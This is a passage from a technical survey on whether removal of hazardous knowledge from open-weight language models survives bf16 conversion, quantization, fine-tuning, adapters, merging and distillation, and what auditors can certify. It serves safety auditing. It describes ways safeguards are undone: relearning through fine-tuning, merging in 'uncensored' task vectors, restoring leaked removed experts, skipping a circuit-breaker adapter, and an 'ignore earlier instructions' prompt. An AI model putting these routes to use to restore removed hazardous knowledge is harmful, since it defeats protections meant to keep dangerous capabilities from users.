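A developer who never quantizes a model can still lose part of an edit. Training software usually keeps weights as 32-bit numbers, while the released file usually contains bf16 numbers, a 16-bit format that keeps only about three significant digits. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, work out which edits disappear in the conversion. If the original weight w₀ is a bf16 number, an edit that increases its size vanishes when

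|edit| < 2^(⌊log₂|w₀|⌋ − 8),

which is half the distance to the next bf16 number. Near 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.000061 apart, so an edit smaller than about 0.00003 disappears. The spacing grows with the size of the weight, so the threshold is always roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the weight.

This kind of loss is more complete than in the 4-bit example, where a small edit still changed some weights that happened to lie near a boundary. Every weight in a model released as bf16 starts exactly on a permitted value, so rounding removes every edit below the threshold. That may be why 83 per cent of the weights in Mishra and Mehreen's edited model had not changed, since they trained with a mixture of bf16 and 32-bit arithmetic.

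Proud and Fram tried to make Qwen3-8B forget how to program in Perl, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They measured how much less likely the model became to write known correct programs. In the saved bf16 copies, this drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller than in the 32-bit training states they came from. An auditor who tested the training state would have overestimated the removal in the released file.

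The size of the effect is uncertain. The result comes from one random seed and the first third of training, and it is a measure of likelihood, not of whether the model could still write working code. Proud and Fram also ran the saved copies in 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding the stored weights may not explain the whole difference. Their follow-up test with four unlearning methods was inconclusive.

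Counting the lost edits would not show whether the removal survived either. In another experiment, Proud and Fram saved eight small fine-tunes that remove a model's refusals. Conversion to bf16 erased 37 to 41 per cent of the intended weight changes, but the number of harmful requests the models complied with changed by no more than eight out of 200.

The rounding method used during unlearning may also affect whether removed knowledge returns after 4-bit quantization. If the software rounds the weights to bf16 after every training step, it can discard the same small update each time, so the updates never accumulate. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) compares ordinary rounding to the nearest value with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates survive on average. After 4-bit quantization, models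 from the ordinary runs regained 20 to 27 points on the news continuation test, while those from the stochastic runs regained 0.4 to 4.2. If this holds for other models and subjects, whether a removal lasts could depend on the rounding method, which no certificate currently mentions.

FP16 has eight times finer spacing than bf16 for weights of ordinary size, so converting an FP16 file to bf16 can also erase edits. Proud and Fram cite earlier work in which that conversion weakened forgetting. A certificate that says only "16-bit weights" is therefore too vague.

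### What an auditor should test

An auditor should test the released file itself, in the number format and with the serving software that users will get. Each official quantized version needs its own test and digest in the certificate. Testing each version adds little time to an audit. Mishra and Mehreen needed one to two hours on a single graphics processor to evaluate each 7-billion-parameter model, although writing new questions for a hazardous subject would take much longer.

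The auditor should also run the unedited model in every format and include control questions on neighbouring subjects. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a test suite for models that handle images as well as text, counts a higher score after 4-bit quantization as recovery of the removed knowledge only if the control score doesn't change by a similar amount. That rule helps researchers distinguish the edit being undone from general repair like that seen with RMU. The distinction matters less for a certificate, because a model that can answer the hazardous questions should fail whatever the reason.

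### Can one format stand in for another?

Passing a removal test at 16 bits doesn't guarantee passing it at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues' gradient-ascent model, for example, recovered most of the Harry Potter text at 4 bits.

A 4-bit copy can pass a removal test because compression has damaged it, so its pass doesn't show that the original model would pass. Schnabl and colleagues propose inferring the original's result from the 4-bit copy's in their attested audits, since a 4-bit model takes fewer resources to test. One of Abitante and colleagues' edited models scored 34.6 on questions about the novels before quantization and 23.6 at 4 bits. The unedited model fell by a similar amount, from 47.1 to 36.4. If a model had to score below 30 to pass, the edited model would pass at 4 bits and fail in its original format.

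Failing a removal test at 4 bits is more informative than passing it. Rounding adds no knowledge of the removed subject, so if the 4-bit copy can answer the questions, the 16-bit weights probably still hold the answers in some form. The 16-bit model's certificate could still be true if it claims only that the model no longer shows this knowledge, but a claim that the model no longer has it would be hard to defend.

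For an open-weight release, the auditor should refuse the certificate in either case, because anyone who downloads the file can quantize it. Users of a hosted model can't quantize it, so if the model runs only at 16 bits, the 16-bit result remains good evidence about the service until the provider changes the format.

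## Does removal survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, undoes most removals that a developer makes by editing a trained model. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents can restore removed knowledge by accident, and so can a hosted provider with a routine update. Keeping the hazardous text out of training from the start lasts longer, as does moving the knowledge into parts of the model that the developer can cut off.

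### When is the certificate to blame?

If the knowledge comes back, the certificate may or may not have been wrong, depending on the new data:

- **Unrelated data**, such as encyclopedia articles on other subjects, contains none of the removed facts. If the model can state those facts afterwards, they were in its weights all along, and a certificate claiming that it no longer had them was false.
- **Related material**, such as harmless biology papers, may teach some of the missing facts and also revive facts that the edit only suppressed. The certificate is to blame for the revival but not for the teaching.
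- **Hazardous text** can teach the knowledge to a model that never had it. The certificate is at fault only if it promised that relearning would be slow.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tried all three kinds of data on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model. The original scored 64.3 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. Two existing unlearning methods, RMU and ELM, and the team's own, K-FADE, each cut this to about 30 per cent. After 200 steps of further training, nearly all of the lost score returned. Training on Wikipedia articles was enough to restore the RMU and ELM models to the original score. The K-FADE model regained less from Wikipedia, but training on ordinary virology and biology papers still brought the knowledge back.

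To separate revival from teaching, an auditor needs a control: a similar model that never learned the subject. Let E(D) be the edited model's score after fine-tuning on data D, and N(D) the control's score after the same fine-tuning. The certificate can fairly be blamed for roughly

E(D) − N(D),

because the control shows how much D teaches by itself.

Training a control costs as much as training the original model, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published a matched set in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without documents related to biological threats. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles didn't change their scores on hazardous biology. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, an editing method that scrambles a model's internal values for hazardous text. Since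 the articles didn't teach the filtered models any hazardous biology, the edited models must still have had that knowledge after editing.

### Why harmless data can restore knowledge

Researchers call this effect benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers removed a passage of a Harry Potter novel from a model, then fine-tuned the model on generic descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage. In another experiment, training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry brought back removed knowledge of business.

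Yoon and colleagues found that the topic of the relearning data matters less than was usually thought. The BLUR benchmark had seemed to confirm that data on a similar topic revives the most knowledge, but its comparison had two flaws. The sets of relearning data differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

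They propose that sentence structure matters more than topic. They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a model forget ten of the authors and checked whether it could still give those authors' full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets. One contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, worded much like the forgotten questions.

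They measured the similarity of two sentences s₁ and s₂ as

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other and |s| is a sentence's length. By this measure, the questions about different authors were about twice as close to the forgotten ones (0.45) as the questions about the same authors (0.23). They also restored more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods. In one setting, a few training steps on them brought names back, while the questions about the same authors restored nothing even after many steps.

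One likely reason is that the edit had taught the model to avoid a pattern of answer, and training on that pattern made it acceptable again. Yoon and colleagues found that similarly worded data changes the weights in nearly the same direction as the forgotten data would. Their remedy, paraphrasing the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, reduced relearning and did less damage to other abilities. That result fits a theory in Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, which predicts that later training reverses earlier training more strongly when the earlier data was narrow. Huang and colleagues tested the theory on safety training and sentiment, not on unlearning.

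TOFU's facts are short and follow fixed patterns, so sentence structure may matter less for biology that a model learned from thousands of papers. Still, an auditor who fine-tunes a model only on neighbouring subjects could miss the data that restores the most removed knowledge, so the test should also include harmless multiple-choice questions in WMDP's format.

### How little training it takes

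Proud and Fram also looked for an edit that would remove a model's skill at Perl programming without noticeable harm to Python, Bash or general text. Edits to many layers rarely met these limits. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46 to 11 per cent within six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop at the right moment. Edits to a single layer met the limits in all five attempts. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in each of the five models. Eight examples can't teach a programming language, so most of the skill must still have been in the weights.

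Hazardous knowledge can return almost as easily. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), negative preference optimization (NPO) lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 26 per cent, and fine-tuning on 60 samples of the removed text raised it to 63 per cent. Those samples are unlikely to contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the fine-tuning probably mostly revived knowledge the model still had. The paper's own method held accuracy to 36 per cent under the same attack, which suggests that developers can at least slow the recovery.

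*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned edited models on 1,020 of the biology questions and then tested them on 255 others. None of the unlearning methods prevented relearning, but some of the gain may be test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on these questions, and a model could learn that trick from the training questions. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. An auditor who measures recovery should do the same, and should test the fine-tuned model in its final number format, since rounding can erase small weight changes from relearning as well as from removal.

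### Moving the knowledge into removable parts

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to make removal last by changing the model's structure. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. It has five steps:

1. The developer finds the experts in each layer that hazardous text uses more often than general text does. It copies eight of them as new "target experts" and weakens the originals.
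2. The developer trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the target experts and the router. General text can change only the original experts and the router, and the model has to process it without the target experts.
3. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous tokens to the target experts and keep other tokens away from them.
4. The developer deletes the target experts and uses a light round of RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge left elsewhere.
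5. Before any further fine-tuning, the developer puts the target experts back, so that they absorb most of what the model learns about the hazardous subject. It deletes them again before release.

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They then fine-tuned every version on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers. On Qwen3.5, RMU was the best of the nine before fine-tuning, with a WMDP biology score of 44.1 per cent against 83.2 for the original model. Fine-tuning raised RMU's score to 78.3, but REX's only from 32.4 to 42.8. NPO ended slightly below RMU, at 76.0, but only because it had removed little knowledge to begin with and its score barely changed.

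Those REX figures assume that whoever does the fine-tuning has the target experts. The developer does, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the public version directly, and much more of the knowledge returned:

| WMDP biology score, per cent | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| RMU, before fine-tuning | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
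| RMU, after fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |
| REX, before fine-tuning | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, fine-tuned with target experts, then cut | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| REX, public version fine-tuned directly | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

To compare methods that start from different scores, Jin and colleagues calculate the share of the removal that remains:

(W_original − W_after) / (W_original − W_before),

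where each W is a WMDP score. For Qwen3.5 this gives 80 per cent for the developer's own release and 13 per cent for RMU. The same formula gives 40 per cent for the public version after direct fine-tuning. A certificate for an open-weight release should quote the last REX figure, because it describes what happens when other people fine-tune the model.

REX did better on cybersecurity. The public versions scored about 36 per cent after direct fine-tuning, against 51 to 59 per cent for the original models. But on Gemma 4, two of the older methods did just as well.

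Jin and colleagues took life-science data out of the fine-tuning mix, so they tested fine-tuning only on unrelated material, not on biology papers or hazardous text. They used one random seed, and the method works only on mixture-of-experts models. It also removes some harmless knowledge. Before any fine-tuning, it lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2, and more than half of the drop came from ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15 per cent of the exam.

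REX also leaves the developer with a dangerous file containing the target experts. When Jin and colleagues put them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. If the file leaked, anyone with the public model could do the same.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of suppressed knowledge because the model never learns most of the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues searched their training data for terms common in hazardous biology papers. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two such terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A more selective version used a small classifier to keep the harmless documents among them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training computation. They saw no loss of ability outside biology.

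They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by editing. The test took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker with a modest budget could fine-tune for longer.

A filtered model can also use hazardous facts supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A certificate based on filtering would therefore cover only the knowledge stored in the model and not what the model can do with a search tool.

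Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen filtering by having the model unlearn during its original training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained small models on web text without most of its medical documents, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

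| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtered documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtered documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtered individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtered documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made relearning take 20 times as much training, and its advantage grew with model size. But two million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. The measure may exaggerate how fast knowledge returns, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style. After a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the ordinary filtered one, but by then it was no better protected than the model with individual tokens filtered out.

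*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sums up earlier work as showing that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing later edits. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the reason for this, arguing that how much information a model holds doesn't determine how fast it can learn.

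A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows the problem. Suppose its prediction is their product. With u = v = 2 the prediction is 4, and with u = 8 and v = 0.5 it is also 4. The two versions behave identically and hold the same information. But a small step of ordinary training changes the product in proportion to u² + v², which is 8 for the first version and 64.25 for the second, so the second learns about eight times as fast. Let τ be the number of training steps that a version needs to recover the knowledge, and B a guarantee based only on the information in the model. B has to hold for every equivalent version, so

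B ≤ the smallest τ among all equivalent versions.

Rosati and colleagues also construct a case in which a model holds no information about the answers and recovers them in one step.

Rosati and colleagues tested the argument on the *Deep Ignorance* models by rescaling some weights without changing any of the models' answers. After 293 training steps on WMDP's biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 60.0 per cent on questions it hadn't seen, and the filtered model scored 45.3. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score to 54.0. A different rescaling slowed the unfiltered model's learning so much that it reached only 42.7, below the filtered model's original 45.3. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

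That goes further than their evidence. They ran each test three times, for 293 steps instead of 10,000, and trained on exam questions instead of scientific papers. Their theory covers only the plainest form of gradient descent, and other training methods need their own analysis. But their objection to certificates holds, because knowing that a developer filtered the data isn't enough to guarantee slow relearning. An auditor can state only that the score stayed below a limit after particular kinds of fine-tuning with a stated amount of data. The auditor's tests should include an attempt to speed up learning by rescaling.

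### Reapplying the removal

A hosted provider can repeat the removal after each round of fine-tuning, because it keeps control of the weights. McKinney and colleagues show that K-FADE makes this cheap. The method changes the original weights W by steps of the form

W + η G⁻¹ g,

where g is the direction that most quickly lowers the probability of the unwanted text, η sets the size of the step, and G measures how much each change would alter the model's answers on text it should keep. The inverse, G⁻¹, therefore favours changes that affect only the unwanted subject.

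The provider saves the total change. After someone fine-tunes the model, the provider adds the same change again:

W_new = W_tuned + (W_unlearned − W_original).

Reapplying the knowledge-removal changes lowered the WMDP biology score again, even for models that McKinney and colleagues had fine-tuned on the hazardous text. Reapplying K-FADE changes worked better than reapplying those from RMU or ELM, but it recovered only some of the original effect.

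A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models could add this step automatically. Each fine-tuned model would still have new weights, so the provider would need to rerun the removal test and check that the customer's training still worked. The method offers no protection for open weights, because nobody can make a downloader reapply the change.

### Adapters leave the certified file unchanged

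Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's digest, but an adapter doesn't. In the common kind, called LoRA, the original matrix W stays as it is and the software calculates with

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices that hold everything the fine-tuning taught. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, B and A might each have 4,096 by 16, less than 1 per cent of the original's size in total.

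An adapter is therefore a derivative even though the parent is unchanged, and a certificate should state which adapters it covers or that it covers none. Merging an adapter into the main weights produces an ordinary new file, which is easier to recognise as uncertified.

Researchers have published little on how well adapters in particular restore removed knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' test on threat-related text, two runs trained adapters and two trained all the weights, but the published curves average all four. An auditor should therefore try both adapters and full-weight training.

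Some methods remove knowledge by adding an adapter to the model. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a LoRA adapter to disrupt the hazardous knowledge and leaves the original weights unchanged. If the developer ships that adapter as a separate file, a user can undo the removal by not loading it. The auditor should certify such a model only after the developer has merged the adapter into the weights, and should test the merged file.

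## Does removal survive merging and distillation?

Merging a certified model with an unedited relative can bring removed knowledge back, because the merged model may keep only part of the edit. Distillation can instead strengthen the removal. A student model that starts from random weights and learns only from a certified model's outputs can resist relearning better than the certified model does. Direct evidence on merging is scarce, and the best evidence on distillation comes from very small models.

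### Merging as arithmetic

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, without training data or a graphics processor. The source models are usually fine-tunes of the same base model. Public hubs host tens of thousands of merged models, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

Take a parent model with weights P. Its developer removes hazardous knowledge by adding an edit d, and an auditor certifies P + d. Someone else fine-tunes the unedited parent to answer medical questions, which adds a change s and produces the sibling P + s. The average of the two is

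½(P + d) + ½(P + s) = P + ½d + ½s.

Only half of the edit is left. In an equal average of one certified model and nine unedited siblings, a tenth would be left.

Many merges use task vectors instead of plain averages. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base, and a merge adds several of them to the base:

θ_merge = θ_base + Σᵢ λᵢ f(τᵢ).

The coefficient λᵢ sets the strength of each ingredient, and f depends on the method. Task arithmetic uses the vectors as they are. TIES discards the smallest changes and, where two vectors push a weight in opposite directions, follows the stronger one. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

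The choice of base determines what happens to the edit. Suppose someone wants to add the sibling's medical skill to the certified model. If they calculate the task vector from the sibling's true base, P, they get s, and the merge P + d + λs contains the whole edit. If they use the certified model as the base, the vector is s − d, and the merge is

P + d + λ(s − d) = P + (1 − λ)d + λs.

At λ = 1, the merged model is just the uncertified sibling. A note that a merge "uses the certified model" therefore doesn't show how much of the removal survives.

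A removal can be a task vector. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes methods that fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtract the resulting vector. *Unmerge* (2026) calculates its edit without training. In a preliminary experiment on 20 invented authors, with one model and one random seed, a statistical test could no longer distinguish the edited model from one trained without those authors. Anyone who has the subtracted vector can add it back and recover the original model.

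### Half an edit may do much less than half the work

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*. They mixed an original model θ₀ with its unlearned version θᵤ in different proportions:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ.

At t = ½, this is the average above without s. On the news articles and Harry Potter novels of the MUSE benchmark, the mixtures behaved much like the original model along much of the path, and strong forgetting appeared only late. Word-for-word recall faded before the ability to answer questions about the text, so a half-strength edit could pass a test of memorised passages and still fail a test of knowledge.

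No published study seems to have merged an unlearned language model with an unrelated fine-tune and then tested for the removed knowledge. The fine-tune's weight change s could bring some of that knowledge back, since ordinary fine-tuning often does.

Merging two edited versions of the same parent is less risky, because both models in the average, P + ½(d₁ + d₂), have been edited. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merges two complementary models as a way of unlearning. Cheng and Amiri averaged five related models that had been through negative preference optimization. The average scored 21.5 per cent on WMDP, against 24.1 for an ordinary unlearned model and 63.7 for the original. Both edited scores are close to chance, so the difference between them means little. The more useful result is that the averaged model kept its removal better when they fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text.

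But merging two models that pass a removal test can still produce a model that fails it. Cheng and Amiri also examined models on paths between two unlearned versions. When the two versions differed only in their random seed, the worst model on the path scored on average 3.0 points worse on forgetting than the worse of the two versions. When only one of the two had learned its examples in a planned order, the gap was 8.8 points.

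### What happens to other safety training

Several studies measure whether safety training survives a merge. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests and avoid harmful output. WMDP scores stayed between 56 and 59 per cent for Gemma-3-12B and between 58 and 63 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. We can infer little from these scores about whether removal survives merging, because neither parent model had been unlearned.

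Their toxicity test is a better guide, because instruction tuning had given the models safety behaviour that the base versions lacked. Gemma's safety score rose from 43.2 to 86.4 with instruction tuning. Blending in about 10 per cent of the base model reduced the score to 58.2, which erased roughly two thirds of the gain. The same blend of Qwen lost the whole gain. If an unlearning edit is equally fragile, blending in a small share of an unedited model could undo it.

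Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Their figures don't quite support this, since every Gemma merge scored higher on WMDP than either parent, by up to 2.4 points, and the Qwen merges did slightly worse than the base on toxicity. The argument also fails if a developer has published only the edited model, because a merge that restores the removed knowledge would then give the public something new.

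Findings on refusal conflict more openly. Ma and colleagues cite some earlier studies in which merging damaged safety and others in which it helped. They tested 120 merges of their own, spanning three instruction-tuned models, two added skills, four merging methods and five merging strengths, and gave each merge 400 harmful requests. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20 per cent of the requests, Llama 3.1 8B with 17 per cent and Mistral 7B with 48 per cent.

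Adding a mathematics skill raised compliance on Mistral and lowered it on Qwen and Llama, though the researchers attribute most of the drop to errors in scoring copyright requests. Adding the task vector of an "uncensored" fine-tune raised compliance to as much as 61 per cent on Qwen and 54 per cent on Llama. The choice of merging method made little difference.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tunes of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model at equal strength. One had learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other to grade how harmful a medical request was. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 88 per cent for the refusal model alone. Accuracy at grading harm fell from 77.0 per cent to at most 12.9 per cent.

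The designs differ in how much of the safety training they leave in the merge:

| Study | Safety training in the merge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 90 per cent strength, diluted with the base | most or all of the gain on toxicity lost |
| Choudhary and colleagues | half strength, beside another skill | most refusals kept |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | full strength, in the model that receives the skill | refusal held on two models and weakened on the third |
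| Ma and colleagues, uncensored | full strength, opposed by the added vector | refusal weakened on all three |

Refusal survived at half strength in one study, while resistance to toxic output collapsed at 90 per cent strength in another, so strength alone doesn't explain the results. Choudhary and colleagues point to how much training changed the models. Their refusal training used about 262,000 examples and altered each layer four to five times as much as the harm-grading training, which used about 9,000. When they cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the refusal model refused 77 per cent of harmful requests before merging. Merging by plain averaging reduced this to 59 per cent, and merging with a combination of DARE and TIES reduced it to 29 per cent.

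Unlearning edits are usually small, so they would probably fare more like the harm-grading skill than like refusal. TIES looks especially risky because it would discard an edit wherever a sibling's larger change moved the same weight in the opposite direction. This is an inference from one small model and a different kind of training. An auditor could check it with little effort by merging the certified model with a few popular siblings in several proportions and repeating the removal test.

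Test results also depend on the choice of questions. Ma and colleagues found that merged models that looked equally safe on fixed requests could differ sharply in safety once an attacker adapted the requests to the model.

### Distillation passes on outputs, not weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token k a probability p_T(k), and the student gives it p_S(k). Training reduces the difference between them, usually measured as

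Σₖ p_T(k) · log(p_T(k) / p_S(k)),

which is zero when the two agree. If the student starts from random weights, it can learn only what the teacher's outputs show. Knowledge that an edit has suppressed may still be in the teacher's weights, but the student never receives those weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and tried to remove the Korean. They also trained a 300-million-parameter model on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division. For comparison, they trained models on data with the unwanted subject filtered out.

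One experiment isolates the effect of the starting weights. Researchers trained two student models to copy a filtered model until their outputs nearly matched. One student started with random weights and the other with the weights of the full model, which knew the unwanted subject. The researchers then fine-tuned each student on that subject for 500 steps, tried ten learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. The student that started with the full model's weights relearned the subject quickly, while the other relearned it about as slowly as the filtered model. An auditor who compared only the students' answers before fine-tuning would have found almost no difference between them.

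A developer who needs unlearning normally has no filtered model to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with edited teachers. They used three editing methods:

- gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a constraint to protect other knowledge
- maximum entropy, which makes the model's predictions on the unwanted subject as uncertain as possible
- RMU, which pushes the model's internal values on the unwanted subject in a random direction

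They then distilled each edited model into a student with random weights. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the filtered models.

Distillation doesn't make up for a poor edit. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher answered only 62 per cent of addition and subtraction problems correctly and still solved 6.8 per cent of the forbidden ones. The maximum-entropy teacher solved 80 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively.

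The students received as many training updates as the original models had, which would be very expensive for a large model. But the edits needed labels on less than 0.01 per cent of the data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

### A cheaper version called UNDO

Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model instead of starting again from nothing. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), has three steps. The developer edits the model, damages a copy of it, and then distils the edited model into the damaged copy. The damage follows the formula

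θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_edited + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student is completely random. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value and gains a little noise.

More damage slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35 per cent of the original training data in the language test and 20 per cent in the arithmetic test. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model trained on filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed to train that model.

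The results on hazardous knowledge are less impressive. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and measured what was left of its general knowledge, using MMLU:

| α | MMLU score after repair, per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25, the level of guessing |

They had to stop at 0.25, so the student began with each old weight at three quarters of its value. Even so, it regained hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge more slowly than models that had only been edited. But other methods designed to resist relearning offered a similar balance between protection and lost ability.

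Lee and colleagues blame insufficient repair, since they used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the amount used to train Gemma originally. That is plausible, because the small models needed much more data. A company with the full training set might do better, but nobody has shown this yet. The strongest evidence that distillation makes removal last still comes from removing Korean and multiplication.

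### Students that start from the original weights

Some methods use distillation without giving the student fresh weights. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) turns the original model into the teacher by adding a hidden instruction, such as one to respond as if it had never known about Harry Potter. The student is a second copy of the original model that doesn't see the instruction. It learns to match the teacher's scores for the teacher's top candidates for the first token of an answer.

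On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the score on Harry Potter questions fell from 32.1 to 4.3, while the MMLU score hardly changed. On Zephyr-7B, the WMDP biology score fell from 63.7 to 29.4 per cent. A prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions restored most of the teacher's Harry Potter knowledge but very little of the student's, because only the teacher had been given such instructions.

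Zhong and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. Their student may well relearn it quickly, because it began with all the original weights, as did the fast-relearning student in the Korean and arithmetic experiments. A certificate that says only "removed by distillation" would omit the most important fact, which is what weights the student started with.

Another experiment used a badly damaged teacher. Gradient ascent had reduced its Harry Potter score to zero and wrecked much of its general knowledge. The student that copied it scored 17.4 on Harry Potter, so it inherited only part of the forgetting. It also inherited some of the damage, and its score on material it was supposed to keep fell from 84.3 to 42.9. When the student copied the teacher only on Harry Potter questions, its score on the material to keep recovered to 77.8, but its Harry Potter score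 was still 18.0.

### What a student inherits

A distilled student is most likely to inherit a removal if it starts from random weights. If it starts from the unedited parent or the edited model, it keeps whatever knowledge is hidden in those weights. UNDO falls somewhere between these cases, depending on α.

The training text also matters. In the language test, half of the text Lee and colleagues used for distillation was Korean, but the student learned to match an edited teacher's poor predictions, not the real next words. Ordinary training on the same kind of text had taught the original model Korean, so a developer who mixes distillation with ordinary training on unfiltered web pages could teach the student the removed subject directly.

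A second teacher can bring the knowledge back even if the distillation text never mentions it. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) reports that students learned about subjects that were in a teacher's training but not in their own, though they tended to lose this knowledge when they moved on to another teacher. No one has tested whether an uncertified language model would pass on hazardous knowledge this way, but certifying the first teacher does not guarantee that the student will stay free of it.

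Adding more unlearned teachers doesn't necessarily help either. When Zhong and colleagues averaged the outputs of three teachers unlearned by different methods, the student's Harry Potter score rose from 4.3 to 7.9 and its MMLU score fell from 61.5 to 45.4.

A merged model keeps measurable traces of its parents' weights, but comparing weights cannot show that a student trained from random weights was distilled from a particular teacher. The two may not have the same number of weights. To claim that such a student inherited a removal, its maker would have to document the starting weights, the training text and every teacher.

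## Could a certificate extend to models derived from an open release?

A certificate for an open release could cover derivatives that the auditor has tested individually, and perhaps those made by changes the auditor has already tried on the parent. It can't safely cover every descendant because there are too many to track, many don't name a parent, and proof that a model descends from the certified one doesn't show that the knowledge is still absent.

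### How many derivatives are there?

Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, held 1.86 million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped them as family trees. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counted 2,556,240 on February 3, 2026. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, puts the total at 3,265,679 on November 23, including 441,895 text-generation models. Between those two dates, the hub grew by about 2,400 models a day. Ritch writes that most open language models are built from other language models, though not all models on the hub are derivatives.

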